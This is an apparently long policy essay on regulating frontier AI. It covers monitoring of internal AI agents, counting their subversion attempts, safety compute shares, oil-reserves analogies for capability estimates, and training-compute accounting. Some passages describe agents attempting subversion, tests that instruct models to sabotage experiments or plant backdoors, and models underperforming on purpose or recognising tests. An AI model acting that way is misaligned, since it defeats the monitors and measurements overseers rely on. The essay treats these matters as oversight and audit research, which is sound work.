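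A rise that steep in five months is worth a regulator's attention, but the level depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic had already said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Depending on the definition, the reported automation of Anthropic's research could be 0%, 26%, 80% or 90%. A standard for all developers would have to define the list of tasks, whether to weight them by number, staff hours or compute, and whether to count tasks that AI did or tasks that AI could have done. An AI model judges the level of automation, and PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, notes that outside verification would require a third party or another company's model to check that judge.

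### Monitoring agents and counting incidents

Anthropic's oversight figures cover the AI agents that do research and engineering on its most-used internal platform, about 30,000 at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and, according to Business Today, flagged one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

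Coverage of 100% is easy to define and to check against logs, but it is a weak guarantee, because a monitor that approved everything would also have 100% coverage. The low rate of blocked actions is as ambiguous as a low count of incidents. PyTorchKR lists two things an outsider would need to interpret it: the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor detects, and an independent attempt to get past the monitor. Chan and colleagues' oversight tests would supply the detection rate. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant a backdoor in a copy of its working environment, and count how often the company's defences caught the attempt. The rules would also have to name the systems in scope. Otherwise, a company could report full coverage of its main platform and leave out a smaller one.

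Incident counts should be reported with the developer's detection rate. Suppose one developer catches 90% of its agents' attempts at subversion and reports 45, while another catches 30% and reports 20. Dividing each count by the detection rate gives about 50 attempts for the first developer and 67 for the second, so the second had more attempts despite reporting fewer. If regulators penalise high counts, the easiest response for developers is to monitor less. The estimates are rough because detection rates are measured in tests, and an agent instructed to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one misbehaving unprompted.

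Chan and colleagues propose counting attempts whether or not they succeed, which covers far more than California's definition of a critical safety incident. For each attempt, the company would record what the AI system tried to do, how staff or software detected it, how severe it was, and whether it looked deliberate or came from a misunderstood instruction. People will disagree about whether an attempt was deliberate, so an auditor should see the underlying files as well as the total. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it disclosed six. Nobody can judge whether that number is high without a shared definition and a detection rate.

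### What counts as safety

Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process," as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). This is true of total compute, but the share used for safety is much harder to verify because someone has to decide what each computing job was for.

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Within the research led by AI, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. Soni adds that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason.

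The choice of categories can easily double the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a company might disclose its compute:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding back into training | 2% |
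| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety work, safety gets 4% of the company's compute, or 5.9% of its research compute. If the misuse classifiers also count as safety research, safety's share of research compute rises to 11.1%. The company could report any of these figures without changing the computing jobs it runs.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities is harder to classify. For example, research that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This looks stricter than Anthropic's rule, so the safety share for the same week in July might have been below 6% under their definition.

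In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary around capabilities work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. They say the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they decided against it partly because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for safety work if auditors found their more detailed definition too hard to apply. That would make the rule easier to enforce but remove the separate safety figure.

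Logs are of limited help. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would record who ran each research job, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. PyTorchKR mentions a similar check for Anthropic's figure, in which an outsider would rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs.

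Even if compute were classified perfectly, the share used for safety would be an incomplete measure of safety effort. Some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips, as Anthropic noted. One week is also a short period, and a company that picks the week can pick a flattering one. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, each covering the full two weeks.

### Minimum shares enforced by auditors

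So far, these figures only inform regulators. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published by a forecasting group in August 2026, would set legal limits on them. The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. Its options include a temporary pause, a ban on using recently trained models for AI research, and minimum shares of compute. The last of these depends most on reported metrics.

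Under the proposal, each frontier company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. These are shares of all compute, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. As a share of research compute, the proposal's safety minimum would be about 83% (25 of the remaining 30 percentage points). Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the allocations. The government would also have frontier models tested, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums according to how fast a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising.

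AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, so its preferred rule would instead require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on compute set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mostly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging what it was for.

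Companies that have to publish their experiments may keep their best models and production code out of those experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter. AI Futures Project would therefore allow pre-approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for more redactions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety research.

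Publication also weakens, but does not remove, the incentive to do capability work. In its modelling, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. That would double the effective capability effort from 5% to 10%.

A company could also get around the categories by having an outside customer generate training data on compute that counts as customer service, then buying the data. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customer data. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic reporting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would exceed the 5% left for capabilities, so a company could double its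 capability research without the auditors knowing for sure.

A company that wanted looser limits could also game the capability measurements by training its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to bring out its real ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

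A minimum safety share also doesn't specify where the extra compute comes from. Gan (2026) modelled the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early cut an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research gave a result within one percentage point of this. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the source of the compute affects what customers lose and when new capabilities arrive. Regulators would need the full compute allocation to identify that source.

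AI Futures Project would prefer to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and to cap that risk directly, perhaps at 1% a month, rather than set targets for compute shares. A fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, and the group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater. But companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply to every company equally, and cheating on them is easier to prove.

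Timing may be the most serious practical objection. AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose some form of pacing almost immediately, but concedes that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may take an act of Congress. Such laws are slow to take effect, as the Illinois audit requirement shows. If Congress passed one in early 2027 with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, it would take effect in the second half of 2028. The group's members wanted aggressive pacing in place by roughly the time AI could fully automate software engineering. In August, their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, so the law would be late by some of their estimates.

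AI Futures Project proposes running pilots before any law requires them, beginning with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, and vetting auditors and negotiating their access in advance. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor metrics like the ones it published and have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It also expects its current numbers to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace. Figures gathered before any limit applies are therefore a useful baseline, since companies have less reason to distort them.

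## Defining the quantities on the model of oil, gas and mining reserves

A developer can add up its computing bills, but it has no complete record of what a model can do. It tests the model and estimates the capabilities that the tests don't reveal. Oil companies similarly drill a few wells into a reservoir and estimate how much oil they expect to recover over the following decades. They report this estimate to investors as a range divided into standard classes, with rules about the evidence each class needs.

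The closest comparison in writing on AI seems to be O'Reilly's analogy with financial accounting, which *What Can AI Learn from Accounting Standards?* (2025) restates. Reserves reporting adds to that analogy a way to handle quantities that nobody can observe directly when the report is due.

### Proved, probable and possible

Companies listed in the United States follow the reserves rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which exist to protect investors. Many engineers and governments elsewhere use a system from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) and six other professional bodies, published as SPE's *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018). Both divide reserves into three classes. For a single field, in millions of barrels, they might look like this:

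| Class | Amount in the class | Running total | Chance of recovering at least the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 80 | 80 | 90% |
| Probable | 20 | 100 | 50% |
| Possible | 20 | 120 | 10% |

The percentages apply to the running totals, so the company has a 50% chance of recovering at least 100 million barrels, the sum of its proved and probable reserves. Engineers call the three totals 1P, 2P and 3P, or P90, P50 and P10. P90 is the lowest total because the company has a 90% chance of recovering at least that much.

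Engineers calculate these totals in two main ways. In the probabilistic method, an engineer gives a range of possible values for each input, such as the volume of rock and the share of it that holds oil. A computer calculates a result for each of thousands of combinations drawn from those ranges, and the proved figure is the amount that 90% of the results equal or exceed. In the deterministic method, the engineer picks one value for each input and calculates a single result. SPE expects the two methods to give comparable answers and wants the engineer to be ready to explain any material difference.

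Proved reserves must be recoverable with "reasonable certainty", a phrase the SEC used for decades without defining. SEC staff noted in *Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (2000) that the engineers' society had set 90% as the standard for probabilistic estimates, while many companies using deterministic methods reported a median or best estimate as proved. Two honest companies could therefore have reported 80 million and 100 million barrels for the field in the table.

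The SEC's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009) closed most of this gap. Reasonable certainty now means a probability of at least 90% if the company uses probabilistic methods, and "a high degree of confidence" if it uses deterministic ones. The SEC had proposed different wording for deterministic methods, but switched to the engineers' phrase after commenters warned that two definitions would cause confusion. The SEC also added a test that people can apply afterwards. As data accumulate, the estimate of what a field will yield should be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall.

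SPE's system rates whether a project will go ahead on a second scale, separate from the one for how much oil it would recover. Reserves belong to projects that are commercially viable and that the company firmly intends to develop. "Contingent resources" are in known deposits but still face an obstacle, such as the lack of a market, and "prospective resources" are in undiscovered deposits. A company must put its low and high estimates for a project in the same group.

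### Evidence and fixed conditions

The SEC's definitions also limit what a company can infer from its data. Under Rule 4-10 of Regulation S-X (eCFR, *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*), the proved part of a reservoir is the part the company has drilled, plus neighbouring rock that it can judge with reasonable certainty to be continuous with the drilled part. If no well has reached the depth where oil gives way to water, proved reserves generally stop at the lowest point where a well found oil. There may be much more oil below, but the company cannot count it as proved without reliable evidence of a deeper boundary.

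A company may support its estimate with results from a similar reservoir. The two must share a geological formation, environment of deposition, structure and natural source of pressure, and the comparison reservoir's properties, taken together, must be no more favourable than those of the reservoir being estimated. This stops a company from using results from its best field to support its estimate for a worse one.

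The rule also accepts any "reliable technology", meaning methods that have given consistent, repeatable results in field tests of the same formation or a comparable one. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement that the technology be widely accepted, because that would have excluded methods companies had developed in-house. Its staff also decided against publishing a list of approved technologies. According to SEC guidance (2013), each company must document that its methods work and show officials the evidence on request.

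Reserves also depend on the oil price, since a well that makes money at $90 a barrel may lose money at $50. The SEC therefore sets the price that companies use. Companies once used the price on the last day of their financial year, so one unusual day could change their reserves. They now average the prices on the first day of each of the previous 12 months, unless a contract sets the price. The average is meant to make companies' figures comparable, even if it doesn't predict future prices. A company that expects different prices can add a table showing its reserves at other prices. SPE likewise forbids "split conditions", in which a company calculates its low estimate under one set of commercial assumptions and its high estimate under another.

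### Measured, indicated and inferred minerals

Mining companies classify their estimates mainly by the quality of the evidence. The two best-known standards are Australasia's JORC Code and Canada's National Instrument 43-101 (NI 43-101), which regulators introduced after the Bre-X gold fraud. Both divide mineral resources into three classes by how well the company knows what lies between its drill holes. A resource is inferred if the samples suggest, but do not verify, that the ore continues from one hole to the next. It is indicated if the company has enough evidence to assume continuity and begin planning a mine, and measured if the evidence confirms continuity and supports detailed planning.

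A resource becomes a reserve only after the company has studied whether it can mine, process and sell the ore profitably and legally. A measured resource can become a proved or a probable reserve, but an indicated resource can become only a probable one. An inferred resource cannot become a reserve until more drilling has moved it to a higher class. NI 43-101 forbids companies from combining inferred resources with the other classes in a single total.

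Neither code requires a probability for its classes. This may suit AI better than the oil industry's percentages, at least at first. A developer that has released eight models has little basis for claiming a capability estimate has exactly a 90% chance of being right. But it can report whether an outside team repeated the test, or anyone trained the model further to bring out more of its ability. JORC also has a long checklist covering sampling, drilling and analysis, and a company reporting important results for the first time must address each item or explain why it hasn't. A regulator could write a similar checklist for model testing without settling any question about probabilities.

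### Adding up ten fields

Suppose a company has ten fields like the one in the table, each with an average estimate of 100 million barrels and a 90% figure of 80 million. The ten 90% figures add up to 800 million barrels. The company has far more than a 90% chance of recovering that much, because the ten fields would have to do badly on average for the total to fall below it.

If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the 90% figure lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average. A gap of 20 million barrels therefore implies a standard deviation of about 15.6 million for each field. If the fields are independent, the standard deviation of the total is larger by a factor of √10, not 10, which makes it about 49.4 million. The 90% figure for the total is then

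1,000 − 1.28 × 49.4 ≈ 937 million barrels.

The chance of recovering less than 800 million barrels is about 1 in 40,000. Adding the ten 10% figures, by contrast, overstates the high end of the range. The sum is 1,200 million barrels, but there is only a 10% chance of recovering more than about 1,063 million.

All of this assumes the fields are independent. If every pair of fields has a correlation of 0.5, the 90% figure for the total falls to about 852 million barrels, and if the fields are perfectly correlated, it falls to 800 million.

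The SEC nevertheless lets companies use probabilistic methods only within a field or property. Above that level, Item 1202 of Regulation S-K, in eCFR's *Disclosure of reserves*, requires them to add the results arithmetically. The SEC gave little explanation in 2009 beyond noting that eight commenters agreed with the limit, which matched SPE's system. Its staff had pointed out in 2000 that probabilistic totals can be larger than simple sums, and had asked companies to reconcile the two.

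The most likely reason is that outsiders would struggle to check the correlations. Fields can share a geological theory, a method or an overconfident engineer, and SPE's *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Petroleum Reserves and Resources* (2001) warned that ignoring such links can understate the uncertainty. A company that wanted larger proved reserves could add 137 million barrels, or 17%, just by assuming that its fields were independent. Simple addition doesn't require that assumption, and any error makes the proved total too low, which is safer for investors.

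Adding reserves arithmetically distorts the total. Mark McLane of the consultancy Rose & Associates calls this "mathematically illegitimate" and says it makes proved reserves increasingly conservative. According to guidance summarised in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), probabilistic addition is more reliable for the 1P and 3P totals if it accounts for correlations. For reporting, SPE recommends adding arithmetically and warning readers that total proved reserves may be very conservative and the 3P total very optimistic.

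For AI, the right rule depends on what the regulator is adding up. Total training compute is the sum of the compute used in each training run, so a regulator could ask for a high estimate for each run and add them. If a developer used the same doubtful conversion factor for every run, the errors would be correlated, and the sum would be close to a correct high estimate of the total.

Capability differs from reserves because the danger may depend on a company's most capable model instead of the total across its models. Suppose a developer has ten models and reports a capability ceiling for each, with a 10% chance that the model's real capability is higher. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model exceeds its ceiling is 65%. To keep that chance at 10%, each ceiling could have only about a 1% chance of being too low. Individually cautious reports can therefore give a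 regulator too much confidence in the company as a whole.

### Comparing old estimates with new ones

US accounting standards require listed oil companies to explain each year how their proved reserves changed. A company that started with 800 million barrels and ended with 770 million might have produced 60 million, discovered 50 million and cut its earlier estimates by 20 million. An investor who saw only the two totals would not learn about the cut.

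Under the SEC's definition, such revisions should usually be upward. A company that keeps cutting its proved reserves was probably not reasonably certain of them to begin with. Large cuts do happen. In 2004, Shell announced that it would reduce its reserves by a fifth (Fabian 2021, *Weak auditors and auditing requirements could enable reserves reporting fraud*).

A longer record allows a statistical check. If a company's 90% figures are sound, about two fields in 20 should eventually yield less than the proved amount. If six did, either the company was unlucky or its figures were too high. With sound figures and independent fields, the probability of six or more shortfalls is only about 1%.

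Comparisons of this kind have found bias across the industry. SPE's 2001 guidelines describe a study of prospects drilled off Norway between 1992 and 1997, in which estimates made before drilling were strongly biased upwards compared with those made afterwards. Industry experience suggested that the main cause was overestimating the volume of rock, so engineers knew which part of the calculation to improve. The biased estimates were for undrilled prospects, which are much less certain than proved reserves.

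Regulators also need to enforce reconciliation requirements. The reserves consultancy Ryder Scott (2014) published figures on 60 companies whose filings SEC staff had reviewed. The staff had contacted every company at least once about its filings for 2009 to 2012, and 22% of them in all four years. One recurring problem concerned reserves that needed major new investment. Some companies left out how much of these they had developed during the year, although the rules required the figure.

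### The cautious figure for AI

Investors lose money when a company overstates its reserves. Fabian calls proved reserves an oil company's most important asset and warns that executives under pressure might manipulate them. The SEC's rules are therefore strictest about proved reserves, the low end of the range of estimates, which companies must report. Reporting probable and possible reserves is optional because some commenters feared that these less certain figures would confuse investors and lead to lawsuits.

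A developer harms the public by understating dangerous capabilities, so the cautious figure is at the high end of the range. A rule copied from Item 1202 would make that figure optional, even though it is the most important one. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reserves-style report would feature a number near 1.5, but a regulator worried about being caught unprepared would pay more attention to 2.8.

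The rules for missing evidence also have to change. An oil company that drills less can claim fewer proved reserves, so it has a reason to gather data. AI developers would have the opposite incentive if they were required to report only the capabilities they had demonstrated, because they could lower their figures by testing less. A regulator cannot assume that a model lacks an untested capability the way a report to investors can count undrilled rock as empty. A developer should have to provide evidence to lower its high estimate.

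The rule about comparable reservoirs would also be reversed. A developer could use an earlier model's harmless test results as evidence about a new one only if the earlier model was at least as capable. This would help with a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but rarely with a new flagship model.

The test for revisions is harder to satisfy when it is reversed for a high estimate, which should be much more likely to fall or stay the same than to rise as evidence accumulates. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, which raises the estimate of what it can do. A developer that reports its own best test result as the high estimate will therefore usually have to revise it upwards. The estimate needs to include an allowance for improvements that the developer has not found yet.

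Whether a high or low figure is more cautious depends on the metric. A regulator should worry about overstatement when a developer reports the share of sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches, or the share of its compute that goes to safety. For a capability estimate from a developer listed on a stock market, investors need protection from exaggeration and the public needs protection from understatement. The oil industry already uses one range for different purposes. SPE notes that lenders may require the low estimate, while companies generally use the best estimate to justify a project. AI developers could likewise report the whole range, and each law could specify which end to use.

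### An illustrative scheme for a capability score

The following scheme is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer tests a new model on a capability index and obtains a best score of 150. The underlying quantity is the score the model would reach under fixed conditions if testers brought out its best performance. The developer would report three figures:

| Class | Score | Meaning | Evidence required |
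|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 150 | The model has reached this score | Full test transcripts and a repeat run by a second team |
| Central | 154 | There is an even chance that the real capability is higher | Results with further training and better tools; later gains by earlier models |
| Ceiling | 160 | There is at most a 10% chance that the real capability is higher | All of the above, an outside team's attempts to raise the score, and checks for deliberate underperformance |

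The ceiling would need the most evidence, whereas possible reserves need the least. If the developer could not provide that evidence, the rules would set a default ceiling, perhaps by adding the largest gain that any comparable model had made after its first tests. If that gain was 14 points, the default would be 164, and the developer would have to do extra work to justify 160. A developer might prefer to accept 164, which would be fine unless a threshold lay between the two figures.

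The conditions would play the part of the SEC's fixed oil price. They would cover:

- the version of the tests and of the model, with its safeguards switched off
- the tools the model can use
- the computing budget and number of attempts for each task
- the date up to which the developer must take new testing techniques into account.

All three figures would use the same conditions, including the budget. Otherwise a developer could widen or narrow its range by changing the budget, and nobody could tell how uncertain the developer was about the model itself. The developer could show the effect of a budget ten times as large in a separate table, as oil companies can show the effect of other prices.

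The scheme would also need something like the engineers' second scale, to distinguish models in use, models trained but unreleased, and models only planned. The SEC generally bars oil companies from including contingent and prospective resources in their filings because it considers them too speculative for investors. An AI regulator, however, would want to be told about planned models in confidence, since it may need months to prepare for them.

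A year later, the developer would test the same model again and account for the difference:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated score last year | 150 |
| Better use of techniques that existed last year | +3 |
| Techniques invented since | +4 |
| Removal of questions that had leaked into the training data | −1 |
| Demonstrated score this year | 156 |

The ceiling of 160 has held so far. The three points from existing techniques show how much the developer's original tests missed. The four points from new techniques came from a change in conditions, much like reserves added when the oil price rises. The regulator should still see them, because the model can now do more whether or not the original estimate was sound.

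A year may be too long to wait when developers replace their models every few months, so the rules could also require a comparison whenever a developer files an estimate for a new model. The rules would then have to require the developer to keep the old model and spend computing time testing it. Companies might resist, because retesting a retired model earns them nothing.

The record would take time to become informative. If each of a developer's ceilings had a 20% chance of being too low, twice the permitted rate, there would still be an 11% chance that the first ten all held. Pooling the records of several developers would provide evidence sooner, but a good average could conceal a careless company.

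### What could take the place of production

Oil production eventually tests a reserves estimate, because meters record how much oil the company sells and the field's total yield is known by the time it closes. No single event tests an estimate of an AI model's capability in this way.

Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This is good evidence that developers can report results accurately on public tests when they know others can repeat them. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, where a developer may have a reason to report a low score and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. Retesting also checks the score rather than the capability behind it, so a model that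 recognises a test could produce misleading results in both runs.

Use after release provides another check on a capability ceiling. It can show that the ceiling was too low but can't confirm that it was right, because a model, unlike an oil field, never reaches a point at which people have extracted everything it can do. If a customer gets a model to break into a well-defended network, any ceiling below that level was wrong. If nobody manages it, the model may be incapable, or nobody may have tried hard enough.

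If a regulator blocks a model because of a high estimate, customers won't use it, so their experience can't show whether the estimate was right. Oil companies have a similar problem with reserves they leave in the ground. The SEC generally lets them count undrilled locations as reserves only if they have adopted a plan to drill there within five years. An AI estimate could also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the developer repeated its tests using the latest techniques.

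Forecasts are easier to check. If a developer predicts when its models will reach a given score, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do for their risk tiers, everyone can later see whether it was right. The regulator could compare the forecasts with what happened and learn whether the developer tends to predict progress later than it occurs. This would be closer to checking oil reserve estimates against later production than any check available for the capability of a single model.

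### Definitions that took decades

Efforts to standardise petroleum definitions began in the 1930s and at first concentrated on proved reserves. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) says that it and the World Petroleum Congress published separate but very similar definitions of reserves in 1987, agreed on a single set in 1997 and extended it to all petroleum resources in 2000. The first version of the current system followed in 2007. SPE's *Petroleum Reserves and Resources Definitions* describes the 2018 revision as a consensus that drew on consultants, financial firms, government agencies and oil companies.

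AI developers have no similar body of practice. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes the citing of benchmark figures side by side when differences in method make them rarely comparable. Even revenue figures can be hard to compare, and companies that can stretch those can also stretch measures of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used "annual recurring revenue", which is one month's revenue from recurring contracts multiplied by 12. In PYMNTS's *AI Firms' Annual Recurring Revenue Metrics Draw Scrutiny*, the Stanford professor Chuck Eesley points out that startups' use of such figures is subject to no audit requirements and "no SEC definitions".

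Rules for measuring oil reserves also need updating less often than AI capability tests do. The SEC adopted its main reserves rules between 1978 and 1982 and kept much of them until 2009, though by then companies were complaining that the rules had fallen behind their technology. A capability test can become too easy within a year or two. An AI standard would therefore need a quicker way to replace its tests, with an overlap period in which developers report results on both the old and new versions. Without the overlap, a regulator could not tell whether a change in scores came from the model or from the test.

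From the first year, a regulator could follow the reserves model by fixing the test conditions, specifying the evidence for each class and requiring developers to explain their revisions. The percentages are harder to justify until enough estimates have been checked. Until then, the classes could be based on evidence alone, as they are in mining.

Not every metric needs three classes. SPE allows a single figure when the low, best and high estimates barely differ. Training compute could be reported this way if everyone counts the same operations.

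## Counting training compute under a fixed definition

Developers do not yet count the same operations. They have two sound ways to measure a training run, but the published rules differ on which work to count. In the example below, one model's total is 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations under one set of rules and 1.08 × 10²⁶ under another, and only the higher total exceeds the threshold in the American state laws.

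### Counting from the model or from the chips

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is therefore roughly

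C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula ignores some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found it only about 6% too low. A mistake about the model's design matters much more. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and P should include only those. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the count would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

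The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the most operations a chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum the developer achieved. Suppose the developer trained the example model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days. Each chip has a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the developer achieved 40% of it:

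30,000 × 4,320,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵.

This is 7% more than the formula gave. Utilisation is the input most open to dispute, since it typically lies between 20% and 60%. A developer that claimed 30% would report 3.8 × 10²⁵. The peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers used. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so reading the wrong line of the data sheet can double or halve the count.

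### How an auditor can compare the counts

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators compare an average of the two with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean for this average, while their annex uses the harmonic mean. The two means give nearly the same result, but regulators would have to specify one in a rule.

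Two estimates of training compute are a useful check on each other only if they come from different evidence. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the tokens they processed per second by the number their chips could have processed at full speed. That calculation already uses the model's parameter count, so the chip method reproduces 6 × P × D when it relies on this utilisation figure. An auditor should therefore get utilisation from another source, such as the chips' activity records.

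Those records include operations that most counting rules leave out. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, which would raise the total in the example from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The auditor has to subtract these operations before comparing the figures.

Hardware records cover everything that ran on the chips, whereas the formula covers one training phase at a time, so an auditor can compare the two to look for missing work. Suppose the records for a whole project, perhaps from the kind of log that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep, imply 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the training phases and abandoned experiments that the developer lists add up to 1.08 × 10²⁶, the developer has to explain the other 5.2 × 10²⁵. Those operations may come from something harmless,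 such as safety testing, or from a training phase the developer left out.

It is hard to say how large a gap should count against a developer. Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible one. That limit would catch a wild misstatement but would not resolve a dispute near a threshold, where a difference of a few per cent can matter. A much tighter limit would lead to accusations against honest companies, because the methods' results can differ by a factor of two without any deception.

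Agreement between the figures doesn't rule out fraud either, since a developer could falsify both sets of inputs consistently. Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate based on energy consumption, which EU rules already require developers to document. Records from a cloud provider would also help, unless the provider and the developer belong to the same company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it reviewed, including the EU and the US, had a technical way to independently verify reported compute.

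### One model under different rules

The count so far covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose the developer also spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations on each of the following:

- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the successful attempts
- synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model
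- discarded branches, which are versions of the model that the developer started training and abandoned.

Together with pre-training, these come to 1.08 × 10²⁶. That exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold by only 8 × 10²⁴, so leaving out any one of the three puts the model below it.

Three sets of rules differ on what to leave out of a training compute count. The first is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers. The second is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues proposed the third.

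| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count like any others | Count like any others | Count like any others |
| Recalculation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning | No specific rule, but it is training | Included | Included |
| Synthetic data | No specific rule | Included unless the data are public | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
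| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for staff | Excluded |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | No specific rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Merging separately trained models | Included if the developer trains the result further | Included | Shared training counts once, plus each model's own |
| Allowance for imprecision | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% | 30% error in the estimate | No detailed tracking of items that total less than 20% |

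Applied to the example, the rules give these totals:

| Rule | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Erben and colleagues, if the synthetic data are reusable | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, without synthetic data | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, with synthetic data | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| European Commission, if the synthetic data are private | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
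| Everything | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Every total is well above the EU's threshold, so the choice among them would not change the developer's position there, but it could determine whether the American state laws apply. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data or discarded branches, so the developer of this model could reasonably conclude that the law did not cover it.

The permitted error is large compared with these differences. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 8.8 × 10²⁵, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 6.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.14 × 10²⁶. Developers that notify the Commission must give the figure to two significant figures, which makes it look more precise than it has to be. They must also describe how they made the estimate and document its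 uncertainties. A cautious regulator would compare the high end of the range with the threshold, just as it would want the high end of a capability estimate.

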